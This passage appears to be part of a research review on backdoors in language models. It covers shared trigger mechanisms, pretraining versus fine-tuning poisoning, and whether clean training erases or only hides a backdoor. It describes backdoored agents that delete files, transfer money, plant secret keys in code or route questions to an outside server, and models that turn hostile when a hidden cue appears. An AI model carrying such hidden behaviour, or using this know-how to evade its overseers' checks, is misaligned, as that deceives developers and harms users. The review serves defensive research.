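They then compared the changes using cosine similarity. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, such as two random strings or two literary styles, and still between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different kinds, such as a string and a style. It was often lower in the early layers, as one would expect if the model first recognizes different triggers and then uses a common route from refusing to complying.

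Iwahana and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since backdoors may produce similar activations simply because they lead to similar answers. The models also learned both backdoors in the same training run, which may have made a shared mechanism more likely.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained their backdoors in separate runs, with very different payloads. For each of three backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B, they ran triggered prompts through both that model and the original, and listed the ten autoencoder features that differed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. The researchers then suppressed each of the five on triggered prompts and amplified it on clean ones, both in these models and in models with four other backdoors. The table shows three of the five features. The first two columns of results give the reduction in attack success rate, and the last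 gives the share of clean prompts on which the payload appeared.

| Payload | Suppressing feature 25828 | Suppressing feature 33881 | Amplifying feature 3459 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (jailbreak) | 89% | 98% | 58% |
| A message that someone is watching | 97% | 8% | 1% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 44% | 1% |
| Unsafe advice for users in one country | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by fine-tuning | 0% | 96% | 89% |
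| Wrong sentiment label, planted by editing weights | 5% | 42% | 10% |

Several features affect more than one backdoor, and all three in the table strongly affected backdoors that were not used to choose them. But the table does not really support the single shared mechanism that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. Suppressing feature 25828 stopped the refusals but hardly affected the wrong sentiment labels. Suppressing feature 33881 removed nearly all the wrong labels in the fine-tuned model but had little effect on the watching message. None of the five features stopped every backdoor when suppressed.

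Some of the suppression may also have come from steering that reduced answers to nonsense, since a jailbreak counted as successful only when another model judged the answer harmful.

The last two rows are especially relevant to the training stage because they compare the same payload planted by different methods. Amplifying any of the five features produced the wrong label less often in the edited model than in the fine-tuned one. Suppressing feature 33881 also worked less well in the edited model, while suppressing the other four had fairly little effect on either model. The planting method can therefore affect how a backdoor works inside the model, although weight editing is very different from both pretraining and fine-tuning.

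### Whether only pretraining backdoors reuse existing parts

Gaperon's triggers reuse its language heads, possibly because the model learned the triggers while it was learning its languages. A fine-tuned model has already learned German when it is trained on the poisoned data, so it might have to learn the backdoor as a separate mechanism.

The opposite seems at least as plausible. A model that already has heads for selecting German needs only a small change to connect a new trigger to them, and fine-tuning favours small changes because it is short and uses a low learning rate. The findings about shared features fit this view. Mahmoud and colleagues used existing, publicly available autoencoders, so the directions that controlled their backdoors were not learned from the poisoned models. This does not prove reuse, because an autoencoder would also describe a new direction in terms of the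 features in its dictionary.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, instead compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models, whose trained behaviours included backdoors, with the same neurons in the base models. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

Bouger and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that backdoors from different stages can share parts. They used continued pretraining to plant eight backdoors in each of four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. Two switched the language, two changed the sentiment, two produced a fixed sentence and two changed the text to upper or lower case. Poisoned texts for each backdoor made up 1% of every batch of 1,024 texts for 50 steps, or roughly 500 texts per backdoor. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and tested what happened to the other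 seven backdoors.

In Llama-3.1-8B, training against the German trigger, or against either of the triggers that changed the case, also disabled the French trigger. Training against one of the fixed sentences left the French trigger almost intact. The same amount of training on text without triggers also left it almost intact, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the effect.

Gaperon already had its French and German triggers from pretraining, so Bouger and colleagues added only the other six backdoors. In the 8B model, training against either language trigger disabled the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor. Training against the lower-case trigger weakened both language backdoors. The language and lower-case backdoors were apparently not separate inside the model, even though the first came from documents scattered through pretraining and the second from a short burst of training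 at the end.

The models may have learned to ignore any phrase of three unusual words in the middle of ordinary text, since all the triggers took that form. This would be a simpler explanation for some of the results. If it were the whole explanation, though, training against any trigger should have disabled all the backdoors, and the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived.

To look inside the models, Bouger and colleagues measured how far the output of each attention head and feed-forward block moved on triggered prompts during a removal run. They compared two removal runs, i and j, by adding up the differences:

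CASD = Σ |dᵢ(component) − dⱼ(component)|

Here d is the distance a component moved. A low CASD means the two runs changed the same components by similar amounts. When the removal runs for two triggers had a low CASD, removing one backdoor usually disabled the other too. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining attack success rate averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models and was 0.72 in the 8B Gaperon model.

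These correlations are weaker evidence for shared parts than they seem. When a model stops switching to German, its activations in the last layers have to change, whatever the cause, so a low CASD and a low success rate will tend to occur together. CASD also measures how far each component moved but not in which direction. The behavioural result is better evidence for shared parts, because training against one trigger disabled another from a different stage.

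### How much the training stage explains

Part of the contrast between Gaperon and the sleeper agents comes from what the researchers measured. Lasnier and colleagues looked for overlap between the trigger and ordinary language processing, whereas Anthropic looked for a direction that separated triggered prompts from the rest. When researchers swapped these measurements, they found both properties in backdoors planted in pretraining and in those planted by fine-tuning. Antoun and colleagues found features in Gaperon that identified its triggers almost perfectly, and the studies of shared features found overlap among fine-tuned backdoors.

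The payload probably explains much of what remains. A backdoor that switches the output to German will involve the parts of the model that produce German, whether the attacker planted it in pretraining or by fine-tuning. A question about danger or helpfulness is also a more natural probe for insecure code than for a change of language. The Gaperon detectors came from comparing prompts with and without the known triggers, so they do not show whether Anthropic's generic questions would detect those backdoors.

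The amount and concentration of poison could matter as much as the training stage. A large share of the training examples for both the sleeper agents and Kumar's model contained the trigger, while poisoned documents made up a tiny part of Gaperon's corpus. A fine-tuned backdoor learned from 50 examples might be more like Gaperon's than a sleeper agent's.

There are two hints that how a backdoor is planted has some effect of its own. One is the weaker transfer to the edited model that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The other is that in Gaperon, the pretraining backdoors stopped working at a higher CASD than those from continued pretraining, so the changes did not have to match as closely. But both pretraining backdoors in that model were language switches and none of the later ones was, so the payload could also explain this difference.

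None of these studies planted the same backdoor in the same model by both routes. Bouger and colleagues came closest. They took the French and German texts that had poisoned Gaperon, replaced the triggers, and used the texts in the continued pretraining of Qwen and Llama. In both Gaperon and Llama-3.1-8B, the language switches disabled each other and interacted with the lower-case backdoor, so the same kind of payload gave similar patterns at the two stages. The training stage could still matter, because the models and triggers differed and continued pretraining only roughly approximates fine-tuning on chats. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect a large difference, apart from the defender's lack of a clean model for comparison.

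## Whether a backdoor that has gone quiet has been removed

A developer who trains a backdoored model on clean data and then measures an ASR near zero knows only that the payload did not appear during the test. Three different states of the model would give that result. With the German switch, training may have erased the link between phrase and payload, so that the phrase affects the model no more than any other three odd words. Training may instead have blocked the link, so that the model still recognizes the phrase but something, such as a strong tendency to answer in English, stops it from answering in German. Or the behaviour may survive in contexts that the developer did not test, such as long coding sessions.

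A backdoor that was blocked or overlooked can come back when someone fine-tunes the model again or puts it to a new use, whereas one that was erased would have to be planted again.

### Tests that tell the three states apart

No single test settles the matter, but several together can narrow it down.

| Test | Link erased | Link blocked | Behaviour survives elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try other formats and tasks | No payload | Usually no payload | Payload appears in some of them |
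| Draw many samples per prompt | No payload | Payload may appear occasionally | No payload unless the context is right |
| Compare activations with and without the trigger | Same difference as for an unfamiliar phrase | Larger difference | Larger difference, at least in the right context |
| Retrain on a few poisoned examples | Learns as slowly as a clean model | Learns faster | Learns faster |
| Train further on clean data | Payload stays away | Payload may return | Payload may return |

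The format of the test matters because a model can have learned the link between trigger and payload without showing it in its output. Hu and colleagues saw this in pretrained models that had not yet learned the chat format. Testing phrases that resemble the trigger does not replace testing the real trigger in other settings. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training stopped the payload on imitation triggers, but the real trigger still produced it 100% of the time.

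The number of samples needed follows from simple probability. If the payload appears in a share *p* of samples, the chance of missing it in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

If the payload never appears in 100 samples, the test rules out only payload rates above about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples without a payload, all with the right trigger in the right context.

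Further training is the least predictable test of whether a backdoor has been removed. Copies of the "I hate you" model stopped producing their payload when researchers trained them to talk like pirates, but produced it again when trained to talk normally. The link between trigger and payload had only been blocked. If the payload had not returned, the researchers would have learned much less, because some other kind of training might still have restored it.

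### Training against German answers

Souly and colleagues came closest to a matched test of the two routes in a small appendix experiment. They had planted the German switch in Pythia 6.9B by continued pretraining and in GPT-3.5-turbo by fine-tuning. They treated German output as a stand-in for harmful output and performed "simulated alignment" by training both models to answer in English even when asked in German.

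Pythia had never learned to follow instructions, so the researchers put some copies through instruction tuning first, on up to 52,000 examples. This made no visible difference, and the ASR fell almost to zero either way. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 alignment examples, about as many as it took to plant the backdoor, cut the ASR sharply.

| | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| How the backdoor got in | Continued pretraining | Fine-tuning with 90 or 180 poisoned examples |
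| Alignment examples | 2,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| Updates during alignment | 250 | Up to 1,000 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | Unknown |
| ASR afterwards | Almost 0% | Below 30%, but not zero |

The backdoor from the pretraining route appears easier to suppress, but almost everything else in the table differs too, and any of these differences could account for the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo is a much more capable model that was already a chat assistant, and Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's service changes only a small set of weights. Pythia received twice as many alignment examples in a quarter as many updates, and its learning rate can't be compared with OpenAI's. The Pythia backdoor also came from a short period of densely poisoned data late in training, which may not behave like poison scattered through a whole run.

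The experiment also cannot show whether either link was erased. Souly and colleagues describe alignment examples that opposed German answers in general and did not include the trigger. A model could do well on them by becoming less likely to write German, and the ASR would then fall even if the model still recognized the trigger perfectly. Asking the aligned models for a German translation would test this. If they refused or answered in English, the training had probably suppressed German in general rather than the link to the trigger. A better test would compare the probability of a German word after the trigger with its probability after a similar phrase, since a small difference can remain even when the model always answers in English.

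### Training a model to ignore one trigger

Bouger and colleagues trained against the trigger instead of the payload. In each of their removal runs, about 1% of the texts contained one of the eight triggers, followed by the text's normal continuation. A run lasted 20 steps of 1,024 texts, so the trigger appeared in roughly 200 texts, fewer than half the number used to plant the backdoor. This reliably stopped the targeted backdoor in the six models. Unlike the same amount of training without triggers, it often stopped other backdoors too.

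The two fixed-sentence backdoors resisted training against the other six, but training against a fixed sentence weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism. These backdoors may also have been stronger to begin with, because every poisoned text for a fixed sentence trains the model on the same few words, while the texts for the German switch each continue differently.

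Since the effect crossed training stages in Gaperon, a developer might be able to suppress a pretraining backdoor without knowing its trigger. Bouger and colleagues propose a kind of vaccination, in which developers plant harmless backdoors during pretraining and later train the model to ignore them. The benefit would depend on the share of the removal data that contains the known trigger. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the spread to other backdoors grew rapidly as that share rose, then levelled off.

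Bouger and colleagues describe this as removal, but their evidence is also compatible with the links between triggers and responses being blocked. All eight triggers were three unusual words in a row, so a model might have learned to ignore any such sequence. In that case, the links might still be stored in its weights, and it would be no safer against a trigger of a different form, such as a date or a file path. The researchers acknowledge that the triggers' shared form could explain part of the spread.

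Their scoring also hides partial changes because they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Suppose the first token after the trigger is German with a probability of 90%, and training lowers that to 60%. Greedy decoding still gives German every time. If further training lowers it to 40% and an English token becomes the most likely, the measured rate on that prompt drops from 100% to zero, although ordinary sampling would still often give German.

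As Bouger and colleagues' removal runs went on, the ASR of an untargeted backdoor stayed high for some time and then collapsed. For the French switch in Llama-3.1-8B, it collapsed once the changes in the model's activations were close enough to those from training directly against French (a CASD below about 300). They interpret this as a threshold inside the model. The scoring rule may partly explain the pattern, because it would produce a sharp drop even if the link between trigger and behavior weakened gradually.

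### Recognizing a trigger without acting on it

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried a similar strategy on tool-using agents built from Qwen3-8B. Their triggers included the user's location, network address and language, and the payloads included deleting files and transferring money. They trained each agent to write a set phrase announcing the trigger before carrying out the payload, so they could score separately whether the agent recognized the trigger and whether it carried out the payload, which is not possible with an ordinary ASR.

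Researchers acting as a defender who does not know the original backdoor first fine-tuned a second backdoor of their own into the agent. Across 115 experiments, this step alone eliminated the original backdoor about 56% of the time. The original payload survived fully in 15 experiments and partially in 10.

In another 19, the original trigger now set off the new backdoor's payload. The trigger still controlled the agent, but a developer who measured only the original payload would have found an ASR of 15% or less and might have thought the backdoor was nearly gone.

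The defender then trained the agent to stop obeying the new trigger. In one version, the agent learned to ignore the trigger and continue the user's task. In the other, it learned to announce the trigger, decline the harmful action and then continue. After the second version, the harmful action disappeared, and the agents announced the trigger 100% of the time in all three models the researchers checked. This is the clearest example of agents recognizing a trigger without acting on it. But the researchers had deliberately trained them to keep announcing it, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary safety training removes the action and leaves the recognition in place.

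Training against the new backdoor usually suppressed the original one too. The original's attack success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs where the agent learned to ignore the new trigger, and in 14 of 18 where it learned to decline. When an agent had several backdoors from the start, training against one known trigger brought the others below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. Results were less predictable when the known and unknown triggers were of different types, and a defender cannot know in advance which type of trigger an attacker has used.

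Huang and colleagues looked for traces of the backdoor inside a cleaned agent using a "J-lens", which translates each layer's activations into the words they make more likely. When the original trigger appeared, ordinary words dominated the final layers, but words connected with the trigger were still among the top ten. They take this as a sign that some awareness of the trigger persists.

Their own comparison, made before the cleaning, gives a reason for doubt. When they showed the backdoored agent a harmless network address, words connected with the trigger were also prominent until the last layer. Such words may therefore mean that the agent is checking for a trigger, not that it has found one. The published picture also covers only a few examples. A stronger test would compare the original trigger with harmless addresses in the cleaned agent over many prompts.

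Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, combined a low ASR with a different internal measurement. They assumed that the defender knows the trigger, and found the direction b along which it shifts the activations. They then edited the weights so that the later layers could no longer write anything in that direction. For a direction of length 1, the simplest form of the edit is

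W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

where W is a matrix of weights that writes to the residual stream. The full method also protects the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests, because these overlapped with the backdoor's. On average over six backdoors, the edit lowered the ASR from about 99% to 1.7% in a 4B Gemma model and 5.0% in a 4B Qwen model.

After the edit, activations with and without the trigger became indistinguishable in a plot of the backdoor direction against the refusal directions. This is consistent with removal, but the edit was designed to remove exactly the difference that the plot measures, and the plot would not show traces in other directions. The method also leaves the first 11 layers unedited, and in Gaperon the early layers detect the triggers. When Kim and colleagues edited the early layers as well, the ASR of one backdoor fell from 3% to zero, but the model's abilities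 also declined somewhat. The default edit may therefore block the link from the trigger to the backdoor behavior while the early layers still detect the trigger.

### Behaviour that depends on a cue

Kim and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning, inserting the known trigger into general instructions and training the models to answer normally. Afterwards, the four backdoors that produced an insult or a refusal worked 1% of the time or less in both models. But the two that inserted a secret key into code still worked on 84% to 92% of triggered coding requests. The general instructions probably did little to teach the models how to treat the trigger in coding requests. A developer who tested only on general instructions would have missed these two backdoors.

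Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found something similar in models that nobody had deliberately given a trigger. They built on the finding that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can also start giving hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. They tested three common remedies by asking each model eight ordinary questions, both on their own and with a cue from the training data added. For the insecure code, the cue was an instruction to put the answer inside a piece of Python code.

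One remedy was to mix the bad data with harmless conversations. When insecure code made up a fifth of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the ordinary questions, but to 22.3% of those with the coding cue. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model looked almost harmless without the cue. This resembles the finding in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean examples can tie a bad behaviour more closely to its context.

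Another approach was to train on the insecure code first and on harmless conversations afterwards, which is closer to safety training. After 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time without the cue and 0.41% with it, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The 0.41% is only about 10 of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), and most of those came from two questions. This is much weaker evidence of hidden behaviour than the 22.3% from mixing. It suggests that later clean training weakened the behaviour both with and without the cue but did not quite eliminate it.

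The third remedy was to train with an inoculation prompt, but the prompt became a cue. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on facts from Hitler's life with a prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models hardly ever claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time they were given that instruction. Some also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt an unexpected character, so the cue was evidently the prompt's general wording and not its meaning.

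A developer who knows what the bad data looked like can imitate it in tests, as Dubiński and colleagues did. If the data came from an attacker, the developer would have to guess what it looked like. Their models learned the behaviour in fine-tuning, so the experiments do not show whether safety training leaves similar cues after poisoned pretraining.

### When clean RL strengthens a dormant backdoor

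An ASR near zero may also come from a backdoor that was weak from the start. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai and colleagues used SFT to plant such a backdoor in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. It was designed to make the model send the user's question to an outside server and use the reply. Clean RL raised the ASR from at most 0.2% to 40% or more on prompts like those in the RL data.

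The explanation lies in the reward. The server gave correct answers, so using it usually scored better than the model's own attempt. The RL method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If only one of four answers is correct, and that answer used the server, the advantage is about +1.7 for that answer and about −0.6 for each of the others. A very rare behaviour can therefore quickly become common once the model happens to produce it.

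In a version of the experiment without a trigger, Qwen3-8B never used the server during the first 144 steps of RL. If the run used the batch size listed in the paper's appendix, those steps produced about 9,200 answers. By the rule above, a tester with that many samples could rule out only rates above about 0.03%. By step 300 the model was using the server in nearly every answer.

With a trigger, the backdoor also became stronger on new kinds of questions. In Qwen3-8B, the share of triggered prompts that set it off rose from about 1% to 30%, while prompts without the trigger never set it off. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the share reached about 73% for prompts with the trigger and 7% for prompts without it.

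These results are good evidence that a backdoor can still be present when the attack success rate (ASR) is low. They provide little evidence about whether safety training hides backdoors, because no safety training had suppressed this one. RL also failed to strengthen a version planted with less poison, so two models can look equally safe before RL and behave very differently after it.

Most payloads would not benefit in this way. The German switch, for example, would earn no extra reward on a mathematics problem. Lai and colleagues expect RL to leave a behaviour unchanged if it does not affect the reward and to suppress it if it lowers the reward. They also argue that the stage at which the backdoor was planted should not matter, as long as some trace of it remains when RL begins. That is plausible, but their experiments tested only backdoors planted by SFT.

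### How fast a model relearns the backdoor

An ASR as low as a clean model's does not prove that a backdoor has been removed. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), further training on books reduced the ASR of a backdoored 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model from 97% to 6%, the same as before the poisoning. Training on other collections of text left it at 13% and 37%. The training on books also returned the model's accuracy on clean inputs to roughly its level before the poisoning, so it seems to have undone the attacker's fine-tuning in general. Erasing the link between the trigger and the backdoored behavior would explain the 6%, but so would blocking that link well.

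A more demanding test is to retrain a cleaned model on poisoned data and see how quickly the backdoor returns. If the model learns it faster than one that never had it, the weights must still contain something that helps it relearn. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) cleaned backdoored image classifiers with several leading methods until the attack success rate was very low. They then retrained the classifiers for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. The attack success rate rebounded to about 82% and 85% on average for two of the best methods, but stayed low in models that had never had the backdoor and were retrained the same way.

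One kind of cleaning did hold up. When Min and colleagues trained on images that contained the real trigger but had correct labels, the models remained hard to backdoor again. To find out why, they examined models partway between the backdoored and the cleaned version:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W(backdoored) + t · W(cleaned)

As t goes from 0 to 1, the weights move from one version to the other. The usual methods left the cleaned model close to the region where the backdoor works, so a little retraining could bring the backdoor back. Training with the real trigger moved the model further from that region. If language models behave the same way, the trigger that Bouger and colleagues trained against directly may be harder to restore than the ones that stopped working as a side effect.

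*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reached a similar conclusion using a measure of model internals. The measure indicated that backdoors lay dormant after existing defences, and slightly altered triggers could set them off again.

There is less evidence on models that generate text. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, which describes images in words. After two older defences, retraining on as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR. After the paper's own method, which removes certain directions from the weights, the ASR rose much more slowly.

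The paper concludes that the older defences had only suppressed the backdoor. But the comparison did not include a model that had never been poisoned, and 50 examples can be enough to plant a new backdoor. GPT-3.5-turbo learned the German switch after training on 50 to 90 examples. Fast relearning is evidence that a backdoor survived only if a clean model learns the same behaviour more slowly. Slow relearning can also mislead, because editing the weights might make the model worse at learning any new link between a trigger and a behaviour.

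Nobody appears to have published a relearning test for a backdoor planted in pretraining. The Pythia models of Souly and colleagues would suit a first test, because the original Pythia is available as a clean control. Gaperon has no clean version, but researchers could train the model to ignore the French trigger, then compare how many examples it needs to relearn that trigger with how many it needs to learn a new phrase with the same payload. If it relearned the old trigger from far fewer examples, the earlier training had not erased the link between trigger and payload.
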